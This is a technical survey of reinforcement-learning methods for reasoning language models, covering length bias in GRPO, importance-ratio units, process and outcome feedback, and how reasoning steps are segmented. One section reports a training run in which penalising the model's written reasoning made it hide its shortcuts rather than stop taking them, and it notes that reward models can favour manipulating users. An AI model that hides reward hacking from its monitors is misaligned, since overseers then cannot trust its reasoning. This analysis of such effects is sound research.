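GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets ten times the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000. This has the same effect as dividing the advantage by length, whereas the true gradient of the expected reward applies the full advantage to every token. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore reduce its penalty by writing more. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones.

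Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, though PPO's formula doesn't include it. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead (1,000 in the table). It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each question counts. If one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it triples the advantages. If four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles them.

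They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Once the reward was rising more slowly, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five test sets, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which trained on only right or only wrong answers, also found the same performance trends with and without the correction.

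However, the bias probably does not explain most of the growth in reasoning length. Liu, Chen and colleagues also measured the length of answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Right answers averaged 621 characters before that training and 4,965 after it, while wrong answers went from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although a bias towards long wrong answers should have made the wrong answers grow faster. The comparison is imperfect because training changed which questions the model got wrong, and the averages leave out answers that hit the length limit.

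Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, were more concerned with text quality. They noticed that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO penalised too weakly. DAPO averages over all the group's tokens at once, so each token in the group gets the same weight apart from its sign. The number of tokens to divide by still varies between questions, so a token in a group of 20,000 gets a tenth of the weight of one in a group of 2,000.

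In a 32-billion-parameter model, the new average slowed the growth in the length and randomness of the text. It raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition test of 30 questions, only from 41% to 42%, while the whole DAPO recipe raised it from 30% to 50%. Yu, Zhang and colleagues had already added a penalty for overlong answers, which may have left less for the average to fix. They didn't report how often the model repeated itself, so the evidence on filler comes from their reading of samples and the length curves.

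### One importance ratio for a token, a segment or a response

The importance ratio corrects for the fact that an older version of the policy wrote the text. Write $\rho_t$ for the ratio of token $t$, $T$ for the length of the response and $n_j$ for the number of tokens in segment $S_j$:

| Method | Importance ratio | What it clips |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\rho_t$ | Single tokens |
| GSPO | $\big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\big)^{1/T}$ | Whole responses |
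| SSPO | $\big(\prod_{t\in S_j}\rho_t\big)^{1/n_j}$ | Passages between blank lines |
| HISPO | $\big(\prod_{t\in S_j}\rho_t\big)^{1/n_j}$ | Segments that end at peaks of uncertainty |

Zheng, Liu and colleagues argued in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that the correction should cover the same unit as the reward, the whole response. The exponent $1/T$ turns the product of token ratios into a geometric mean. Without it, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

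Clipping by token, as in GRPO, and clipping by whole response, as in GSPO, exclude different kinds of change from the update. Suppose a correct response has 1,000 tokens, and one of them becomes five times as likely while the others stay the same. With GRPO's usual upper limit of 1.2, that token drops out of the update. GSPO's ratio is $5^{1/1000}$, or about 1.0016, which is below the upper limit of 1.0025 used in one of the experiments below, so the whole response stays in, including the token that changed. If instead every token becomes 1% more likely, GRPO clips nothing, but GSPO's ratio is 1.01, which is above the same 1.0025 limit, so all 1,000 tokens drop out.

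A clipping range suited to single tokens would almost never affect an average over a whole response, so the range has to change with the unit, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses. This may explain why researchers disagree about how much GSPO clips. *SSPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that it clipped almost no tokens, while others report that it clips far more than GRPO.

GSPO's main claimed advantage is stability on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. *What Broke & Why* reports that about 10% of tokens switch subnetworks at each training step, so the two probabilities in each of those tokens' ratios come from different parts of the model. One GRPO run collapsed at step 10.

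But the ratio itself may contribute little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed GSPO's response-level ratio from the update and kept its response-level clipping. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the learning curves with and without the ratio mostly overlapped. This preliminary test suggests that the unit matters mainly because it determines which text the update leaves out.

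### Segments between the two extremes

SSPO leaves GSPO's averaging alone and computes one ratio for each passage between blank lines. Its full version also changes the clipping range, allowing larger changes where the model was more uncertain. Yang, Chen and colleagues added the two parts one at a time and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests:

| Version | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
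| GRPO | 43.01 | 53.15 |
| GSPO | 44.42 | 53.75 |
| GSPO with passage ratios | 45.54 | 53.99 |
| Full SSPO, with adaptive clipping | 46.72 | 56.00 |

Changing the unit added 1.12 points on the smaller model and 0.24 on the larger one. Nearly all of the 1.12 points came from one test of 83 questions, on which the model solved about four more. Yang, Chen and colleagues also used the same tests to pick the best checkpoint. Moving one clipping setting from 1.70 to 1.75 changed the average by 2.1 points, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. Cutting at full stops instead of blank lines gave 43.71, below GSPO.

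Lai-Dang and Shin (2026), in *HISPO*, cut each response at peaks in the model's uncertainty about the next token, at least 64 tokens apart. Their method also changes the averaging. Segment $j$ gets a share $w_j$ of the response's advantage, and its tokens divide that share equally:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\bar H_j}}{\sum_k e^{\bar H_k}}, \qquad \text{weight of each token} = \frac{w_j}{n_j}\,A$$

Here $\bar H_j$ is the average uncertainty (entropy) in the segment. If two segments are equally uncertain, a token in a 100-token segment gets four times the weight of a token in a 400-token segment.

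They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and sampled eight answers per question. Averaged over six tests, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.8% | 38.5% |
| DAPO | 25.6% | 37.1% |
| GSPO | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| HISPO | 28.5% | 42.5% |

When Lai-Dang and Shin sampled new answers from the same models, HISPO's lead over GSPO in average accuracy shrank to 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −1.48 to 2.01. They acknowledge that they didn't test random boundaries or equal segment weights, so even a real gain could come from the weighting.

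### Mixing units, or changing only the clipping

Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, combine the token ratio $\rho_t$ with GSPO's response ratio $s$:

$$m_t = w_t\,\rho_t + (1-w_t)\,s$$

Their method, DHPO, clips each ratio within its own range before mixing them. The weight $w_t$ is either one half everywhere or larger where the model is more uncertain. On seven mathematics tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the equal mixture averaged 42.6% and the uncertainty-based one 44.3%, compared with 39.7% for GRPO and 39.3% for GSPO. But CISPO, which uses only token ratios, reached 43.8%. CISPO limits the size of a token's ratio but keeps the token in the update, whereas GRPO drops tokens whose ratios are clipped.

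Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ESPO*, give a broader comparison. ESPO computes a ratio for each group of tokens with similar uncertainty, even if they are scattered across the response. The table gives average accuracy on four tests:

| Method | Unit of the ratio | 1.7B | 4B | 14B | 30B mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Token | 22.8% | 34.9% | 41.1% | 33.2% |
| CISPO | Token | 23.0% | 35.1% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
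| GSPO | Response | 20.9% | 33.0% | 41.4% | 33.4% |
| ESPO | Group of tokens | 23.6% | 35.2% | 44.8% | 42.5% |

On the largest model, DAPO computes its ratio per token and GSPO computes it over the whole response, yet their scores differ by only 0.2 points. DAPO and CISPO differ by 7.9 points. Both work at the token level, so the unit of the ratio can't explain that gap, though they differ in more than their clipping. ESPO leads CISPO by only 0.1 to 1.4 points.

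### How GSPO's ratio affects length

GSPO's objective doesn't visibly divide by length, but its gradient does. The logarithm of the geometric mean is an average over tokens, so differentiating the ratio brings back a factor of $1/T$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,(s\,A) = s\,A\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})$$

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that whole-response clipping makes this bias worse. Developers commonly let ratios rise further than they can fall (the limits were 1.0025 and 0.998 in these experiments). Wrong answers therefore reach their limit sooner, and right answers dominate what remains of the update. Since dividing by length favours short right answers, responses get shorter. In a controlled comparison on a model that reads images and text, answers grew longer with GRPO and much shorter with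 GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data prevented this shortening, so the loss function wasn't the only cause.

Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the $1/T$ and leaves GSPO's ratio and clipping as they were:

| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
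| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Removing the division by length made answers longer here, although it limited their growth in the Dr. GRPO experiment. The two results are compatible because the division favours short right answers and long wrong ones, and the net effect depends on which group has more influence on the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the extra length as a sign of better reasoning. The higher accuracy gives this view some support, but they didn't check how much of the added text was useful.

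### Short units are biased and long units are noisy

Neither a token's own ratio nor GSPO's average is the correct adjustment for old data. Suppose the current policy is half as likely as the old one to begin with "Whales breathe air", but just as likely to write "They" after it. GRPO gives "They" a ratio of 1. The correct weight is 0.5, because the current policy would reach that point only half as often. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, therefore multiply the ratios from the start of the response up to the current token:

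$$\rho_t^{\text{cum}} = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\rho_u$$

The product of the ratios over the full response would also be unbiased, but it includes the tokens after $t$. The product of their ratios averages 1 regardless of the earlier tokens, so including it adds noise without correcting anything. If the two policies are close and the token ratios are independent, the full product has about $T/t$ times the variance of the cumulative product up to token $t$. For token 100 in a 1,000-token response, that is about ten times the variance.

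The cumulative ratio still spreads out as the text continues, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ on a logarithmic scale. Their algorithm, CTPO, widens the clipping range at the same rate, from 0.78–1.65 at token 100 to 0.37–7.4 at token 1,600.

The proof of unbiasedness requires an advantage that depends only on the text so far. In practice, CTPO gives every token the advantage of the finished response, which also depends on later text from the old policy. Clipping and dividing by length add further bias, so the theorem applies to an idealized version of the method.

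They tested it on competition mathematics, with models that could run Python code:

| Ratio | 4B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Token (GRPO) | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| Response average (GSPO) | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| Cumulative, fixed clipping range | Not tested | 55.7% |
| Cumulative, widening range (CTPO) | 51.4% | 58.8% |

On the larger model, the cumulative ratio with a fixed clipping range beat GSPO by only 0.2 points. Widening the range added 3.1 points, so the ratio's theoretical advantage appears to depend on suitable clipping.

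### Effects on stability and effects on behaviour

The averaging unit mainly affects the model's behaviour, especially answer length, while the ratio and clipping units mainly affect training stability. The CTPO experiment helps separate these effects because GRPO, GSPO and CTPO use different ratios but all divide by response length, explicitly or through the gradient. Their answers grew at similar rates. LUSPO kept GSPO's ratio and changed only the averaging, and its answers were 51% and 63% longer than GSPO's.

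The training curves of Yang, Chen and colleagues show the clearest effects on stability. GRPO's reward rose at first and then collapsed almost to zero, GSPO's rose more slowly with several sudden drops, and full SSPO's climbed steadily. SSPO also kept the model's choice of words varied for longer. Full SSPO includes the adaptive clipping, so passage ratios may account for only part of the difference.

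The division isn't perfect, because clipping can also change behaviour when it removes more wrong answers than right ones, as in the explanation for GSPO's shrinking responses. HISPO is harder to classify. Its answers grew from about 650 tokens to more than 1,100, and at times nearly a fifth of them hit the length limit, while the other methods' answers mostly stayed between 600 and 1,000 tokens. Each response still has the same total weight as in GRPO, so the growth can't come from a change in how much long answers count relative to short ones. The cause could be the segment ratios or the extra weight on uncertain passages.

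## Feedback on reasoning steps and where errors end up

Most of the comparisons so far count correct final answers or preferred responses. These measures can't show whether finer feedback removes errors or only moves them into text that the feedback doesn't cover. A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a model can stop mentioning a shortcut but keep using it. To detect whether errors have moved, researchers have to count them in at least two places and see how both counts change when the training changes.

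### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and measured how often its final answer was wrong. Human raters then checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each version of the model. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly found six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

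The purest outcome method started with a model prompted with only five worked examples. It sampled 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer and trained the model on them. The simplest process method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models that score a solution after every step. One learned only from whether the final answer was right, and the other from human judgements of the steps. The reward models selected among 96 solutions at test time, and in some runs they also selected the text used to train the language model.

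The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it and gives the share of all problems in which the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong.

| Policy training | Solutions chosen by | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning among right answers | Right answer, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
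| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
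| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

With majority voting, models trained on final answers and models trained on human solutions gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but those trained on final answers reached right answers through bad reasoning far more often. This difference can't be attributed to the unit of feedback alone, because a human solution supplies hundreds of tokens of correct text for each question, while a final answer supplies one to four.

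The third row comes closest to showing errors moving from answers to reasoning. When the model that imitated human solutions was trained further on final answers, wrong answers fell by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems with a right answer and wrong reasoning rose by 0.8 points. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from reaching right answers through wrong reasoning. However, the underlying change, from 11.4% to 12.1%, was not statistically significant.

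The two reward models give a better comparison of label units. After training on human solutions, step labels and outcome labels led to nearly identical results. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step was easier than working out the final answer. Outcome labels can thus produce step feedback if a reward model learns to check the steps. They also warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other settings, bad conduct such as manipulating the user can help a model get a good rating.

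The raters' disagreements limit what can be concluded from the small differences. The 3.4% figure would be 0.0% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 6.8% if one rater was enough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels on the harder MATH problems. They collected 800,000 human step labels and trained a process reward model on them. When it picked one of 1,860 sampled solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right final answer, against 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. Because the two reward models had different training data, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of label covered the same solutions, and step labels still did better.

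But Lightman and colleagues tested only the selection of solutions. They did not train the policy on step rewards, so their experiment doesn't show how such rewards change what a model writes. It also doesn't show where the remaining errors were, because they graded the selected solutions by their final answers.

### Labelling the steps after a mistake

Step feedback needs a rule for the steps that follow an error. Some annotators, including Lightman and colleagues', stop at the first mistake and leave the rest unlabelled. The verifiers in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) similarly report only the position of the first incorrect step. Uesato and colleagues also asked their annotators for the first major mistake, but then labelled every later step as wrong. Other researchers judge each step separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*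 (2025) instructs its verifier to look only at the transition from the previous step to the next.

These rules matter more for recent reasoning models, which often go back and fix their mistakes. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes judging each step by how it relates to an earlier mistake. A step that builds on the mistake counts as wrong ("error propagation"), while a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach counts as right ("error cessation").

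Suppose a model has to work out 17 × 6 + 8:

| Step | Stop at the first error | All later steps wrong | Each step afresh | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 112 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 112 + 8 = 120 | No label | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Wait, 17 × 6 is 102 | No label | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 102 + 8 = 110 | No label | Wrong | Right | Right |

Only the labels in the last column distinguish building on the mistake from correcting it. If a developer used the table's labels as rewards, marking every step after an error wrong would give the model no reason to correct itself, unless the final answer were rewarded separately. With summed rewards, the model would do best to end the solution soon after an error. If each step is judged afresh, "112 + 8 = 120", which builds on the mistake, gets the same reward as the correction. Stopping at the first error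 leaves the later steps unlabelled, so their scores depend on how the reward model generalises.

The wording of a labeling rule can also cause corrections to be marked wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025) marks a step wrong if it rests on an earlier error, which resembles error propagation. It also requires a correct step to be consistent with all previous steps. Read literally, this requirement excludes corrections, because a correction has to contradict the step it corrects.

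These consequences for a policy are inferences from the rules. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on reward models, using two sets of solutions that all had the right final answer. In one set every step was correct, while in the other the model made a mistake and then fixed it. Existing process reward models accepted the following shares:

| Reward model | No mistakes | Mistake, then correction |
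|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

A policy trained on the last of these would often lose reward for successfully correcting an error. However, the labelling rule does not fully explain such failures. The same MathShepherd model rejected many correct individual steps, while a different model that Yang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset accepted many incorrect ones.

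For their own reward model, Yang and colleagues gave the new rule to a language model and had it label the steps. The reward model then picked one of 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and 81.6% of its picks were right, compared with 77.8% for the next best. They also ran a fairer comparison with Monte Carlo labelling, which judges a step by whether the model can reach the right answer from there. Both methods labelled steps in the same solutions, about a million steps in all. The new labels gave a result of 78.6%, compared with 76.0% for Monte Carlo labelling.

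The unit was a reasoning step in both cases, so the 2.6-point difference must come from the labels themselves or from chance. Monte Carlo labels are a poor fit for models that correct themselves, because a wrong step looks right if the model later repairs it. They also depend on which model writes the continuations. Two models gave the same label to only 79% of steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions. But the comparison that produced the 2.6-point difference changed the annotator as well as the labeling rule. Having the same language model label the same steps under each rule would separate the two effects.

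### Separate credit for the query, the extraction and the answer

Tool use has clearer boundaries between steps than a mathematical solution does. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine and a Python interpreter. Their method, CARL, splits each attempt into queries, extractions and a final answer. After each query, the model reads the results, extracts the relevant facts into notes, and then either searches again or answers. The notes replace the raw results, so the model loses any fact it leaves out.

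The only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A value model estimates the chance of success at each segment boundary, and each segment's advantage is the change in that estimate from the segment's start to its end, as in the prefix-difference rule. For the answer, the advantage is calculated with the actual reward instead of the final estimate.

Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.4 and a good search query raises it to 0.7. The model then omits the key fact from its notes, which lowers the chance to 0.3, and it answers wrongly. The query gets +0.3, the notes −0.4 and the answer −0.3. A single advantage for the whole attempt would be −0.4, which would penalize the good query too.

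This works only if the value model's estimate changes when the answer is found or lost. Kumar and colleagues checked 300 pairs of queries and extractions. When the search had found the answer and the extraction kept it, the estimate rose in 79% of cases. When the extraction lost it, the estimate fell in 72% of cases, so more than a quarter of the losses brought no penalty at that step.

CARL used tools more selectively than Search-R1, an existing method that Kumar and colleagues trained with PPO on the same data. On questions that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model could sometimes answer from memory, CARL used a tool 38.6% of the time and Search-R1 82.6%, but CARL was more accurate (87.0% against 77.2%). On the other questions, both methods searched more than 95% of the time. CARL's extractions also shrank during training, from an average of 198 tokens to 84, while the share of their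 text that was relevant rose from 48% to 79%.

CARL also gave fewer confident wrong answers than Search-R1. On 200 questions that the untrained model could not answer from memory, 9% of CARL's responses were confidently wrong, against 24% of Search-R1's. CARL's overall scores imply that it answered only about 28% of such questions correctly, so many of the other 91% of responses must have failed in some way that did not count as confidently wrong.

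Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop from 24% to 9% to segment-level credit, but elsewhere they acknowledge that comparisons between the methods don't isolate credit assignment, because CARL also differs in other ways, such as replacing raw search results with notes. Their controlled tests keep the notes and change how the model gets credit. The table gives accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. MuSiQue is a set of questions that need two to four searches.

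| Segments | Credit for later changes in value | Five tests | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, extraction and answer | None | 48.0% | 21.1% |
| Query and extraction merged | None | 46.0% | 17.7% |
| Same number of cuts, at line breaks | None | 43.6% | 15.6% |
| Same number of cuts, at random tokens | None | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Query, extraction and answer | In full | 40.9% | 12.8% |
| Single tokens | Fades by 5% per token | 40.4% | 11.5% |

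Merging the query with the extraction is the cleanest test of the feedback unit, and it lowers scores by 2.0 points on average and by 3.4 on MuSiQue. Cutting at line breaks or random tokens lowers scores more, although these versions also stop separating the query from the extraction. The placement of boundaries therefore matters even when the number of segments stays the same.

The fifth row shows the largest loss from a single change. It keeps CARL's segments but makes each segment's advantage depend on everything that happens later, which in the example would lower the query's advantage from +0.3 to −0.4. The rule for sharing credit therefore had more effect than any of the boundary changes. The token version is harder to interpret because its credit also fades before reaching the start of a long query.

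Scoring each segment only by its own change also makes the method depend on a good value model. When Kumar and colleagues skipped the value model's preliminary training, average accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.8%.

They also examined where the errors were, by classifying 100 wrong answers that the larger CARL model gave on MuSiQue:

| Cause | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Search engine returned nothing useful | 48 |
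| Extraction lost a fact | 16 |
| Poor query | 14 |
| Faulty reasoning across searches | 12 |
| Wrong answer from correct notes | 7 |
| Other | 3 |

This count shows where the remaining errors are, but not that they moved, because there is no matching count for Search-R1. The share of search failures could be high because CARL fixed other errors but not these. Replacing the search engine without retraining the model raised accuracy from 30.4% to 45.0%, which confirms that many of the remaining errors lay outside the text that the feedback could improve.

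### Testing whether a segment mattered

CARL relies on a learned estimate to decide which segment helped. PROVER, from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), tests one segment directly. A language model judge compares a successful attempt at a task with failed ones and proposes up to four consecutive actions that may have made the difference. PROVER then resets the environment to the states just before and just after those actions, and the policy attempts to finish the task eight times from each. The difference between the two success rates estimates the segment's advantage.

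If two of eight continuations starting just before the segment succeed, and six of eight starting just after it succeed, the estimate for the segment is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. PROVER adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens. In a group where two of eight attempts succeeded, every token in a successful attempt starts with an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 (this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation), so the segment's tokens end up with 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

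Jung and colleagues tested two sizes of model on household tasks, a simulated shop and questions that require searching. The table gives the average score over the three:

| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Credit directly from a judge's labels | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER with random segments | Not tested | 59.7% |
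| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Finer credit helped only when the judge chose where to apply it. Extra attempts alone didn't help, and neither did testing random segments. But on the search questions, 62.5% of the judge's segments earned a bonus and only 19.5% of the random ones did, so the two versions also differed in how much extra credit they gave. A control with the same number and size of bonuses would separate the effect of where the bonuses went from the effect of their total. The reported variation comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't show how much the results would differ between training runs.

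Eight continuations give a noisy estimate. If a segment leaves the chance of success at 50%, the success rate measured after it will still be higher than the rate measured before it about 40% of the time. PROVER discards negative estimates, so these chance differences don't average out, and such a segment would gain about 0.1 on average. With a good judge, fewer useless segments reach the test.

PROVER can strengthen a useful decision, but it never marks an action as a mistake. It leaves the advantage positive for a bad action in a successful attempt and negative for a good action in a failed one. Jung and colleagues measured whether tasks succeeded, so the model may fail less often while still taking just as many bad actions in its successful attempts. Settling this would require raters to check the actions behind successful outcomes, in a count like the one Uesato and colleagues made.

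### Feedback that covers only part of the output

Feedback on only the final answer or only the reasoning leaves the other unjudged. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

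These figures are stronger evidence of relocation than most of the results above because they cover both what the model wrote about its shortcuts and whether it took them. According to a passage from Google's safety report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% over the same training run. Shortcuts therefore became less visible in the reasoning without becoming less common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

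The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. The effect was also incomplete, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The 61% figure refers to how often the reasoning used terms related to shortcuts, not to the share of openly acknowledged shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning.

In ordinary step feedback, a judge marks whether each step is correct. This differs from penalising the mention of a shortcut, but it could have similar effects. If the judge marks down "I will guess that this value is 12", the policy can raise its reward by deriving the value or by stating it without saying it is a guess. It is an open question whether step rewards often teach the second response, and raters who read only the reasoning could miss it. Uesato and colleagues make the related point that the written steps they measured need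 not represent the computation that produced the answer.

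## How the boundaries of reasoning steps are drawn

Step feedback on a mathematical solution needs a rule for where each step begins and ends. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the field has no principled way to separate one thought from the next, and *TRACES* (2026) also finds no agreed definition. The best rule may depend on how a method scores the steps. A judge that reads a step needs text that makes sense as a unit, but a method that measures how a step changes the chance of success can divide the text anywhere, even in the middle of a number.

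### Rules for cutting a solution into steps

The most common rule starts a new step at each blank line. It takes little computation and works with any model. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that this gives about eight steps per solution on the MATH problems. But models often put blank lines around equations. In an example from *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the rule splits the simplification of one term into at least five pieces, one of which is only "Similarly, for the second term, we have:". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* warns that a reward model may give a low score to a valid fragment like this just because it stops at an awkward point.

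Developers can also ask the policy to mark its own steps. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) prompts the model to write headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", and uses them as boundaries if they form a valid sequence. The model then decides how long each step is, so training it on step rewards may teach it to move the headings. *TRACES* notes that step tags use extra tokens, and that asking for them can cause mistakes because pre-training doesn't teach this task. In *PDCR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) decided against tags that a model must be trained to write, because their method skips that fine-tuning. They split the text at line breaks and sentence ends instead.

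Xiong and colleagues have another language model draw the boundaries. They instruct it to divide the solution into pieces that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation, and to start a new piece when the solution moves from solving to checking. They then fine-tune the policy on the tagged text, so it learns to write the tags itself. The five fragments in their example become part of a single step. Longer steps also reduce the compute needed for Monte Carlo labelling, because there are fewer steps to label.

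Some methods also use keywords such as "wait" and "therefore" to place boundaries, which works only in the languages the keyword list covers. The algorithm in *ATTNPO* (2026) always starts a new step at an expression of doubt such as "Wait". It starts a piece at a word that moves the argument on ("First") or sums it up ("Therefore") only if the word follows a blank line, and it then merges that piece with a neighbour. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a keyword list too, and its counts for four reasoning models work out at 55 to 71 tokens per segment.

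In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) end a step at each token to which the model gave an unusually low probability. They set the threshold so that about 2% of tokens become boundaries. In mathematical text, only 2.7% of the cuts fell on line breaks, while 21% fell inside formulas, which made up less than 4% of the tokens. The rule therefore often splits a calculation, sometimes between two digits. Song and colleagues treat such cuts as false alarms. Their confidence rule smooths the probabilities, keeps only local minima and filters the candidates by token length. Guo and colleagues want cuts at digits, because a solution may go wrong at a digit. They count the tokens with a probability below 90%, which they call cutpoints, and put the same number of them (usually five) in each segment.

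Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before it chose a token, whereas confidence depends on the token it chose. An unlikely word in a predictable place therefore has low confidence but doesn't create an entropy peak. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cuts the response at the five tokens with the highest entropy, leaving out any within ten tokens of an earlier cut. A response has at most six segments, so segments average at least 50 tokens in a 300-token solution and at least 200 in a 1,200-token one. Yin and colleagues instead used an entropy cutoff in RLHF, which lets the number of segments grow with the length of the response.

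Some methods ignore both meaning and uncertainty. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) groups roughly the same number of tokens into every step.

### One mistake under three rules

Suppose a baker packs 12 boxes of 15 rolls and sells 130 of the rolls. A model has to work out how many are left:

> Each box holds 15 rolls, so the total is:
>
> 12 × 15 = 170
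>
> Wait, some rolls were sold. 170 − 130 = 40
>
> Therefore, 40 rolls are left.

The total should be 180 and the answer 50. Suppose the chance of reaching the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the model writes the 7 in "170", and that each step's advantage is the change in that chance over the step. Whichever step contains the 7 then gets an advantage of −0.8. For the confidence rule, suppose that every digit is a token and that the model had low confidence in only two tokens: the 2 in "12" (it could have started with 15 instead) and the 7 in "170".

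| Rule | Steps | Text that gets −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 4 | 12 × 15 = 170 |
| Discourse words (ATTNPO) | 2 | Each box holds 15 rolls, so the total is: 12 × 15 = 170 |
| Low confidence | 3 | × 15 = 17 |

Splitting at blank lines confines the penalty to the false equation, but it leaves "so the total is:" as a fragment that a judge could misread. The discourse rule keeps the whole thought in one step, so the penalty also covers the true opening. The confidence rule ends the penalised step at the wrong digit, but "× 15 = 17" would mean little to a judge without the earlier text. If the model had given the 7 a high probability, this rule would have put everything after "12" in one step and penalised all of it.

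Guo and colleagues can use a mask to narrow the penalty further, to only the uncertain tokens in a segment. In this example, only the token "7" would get −0.8.

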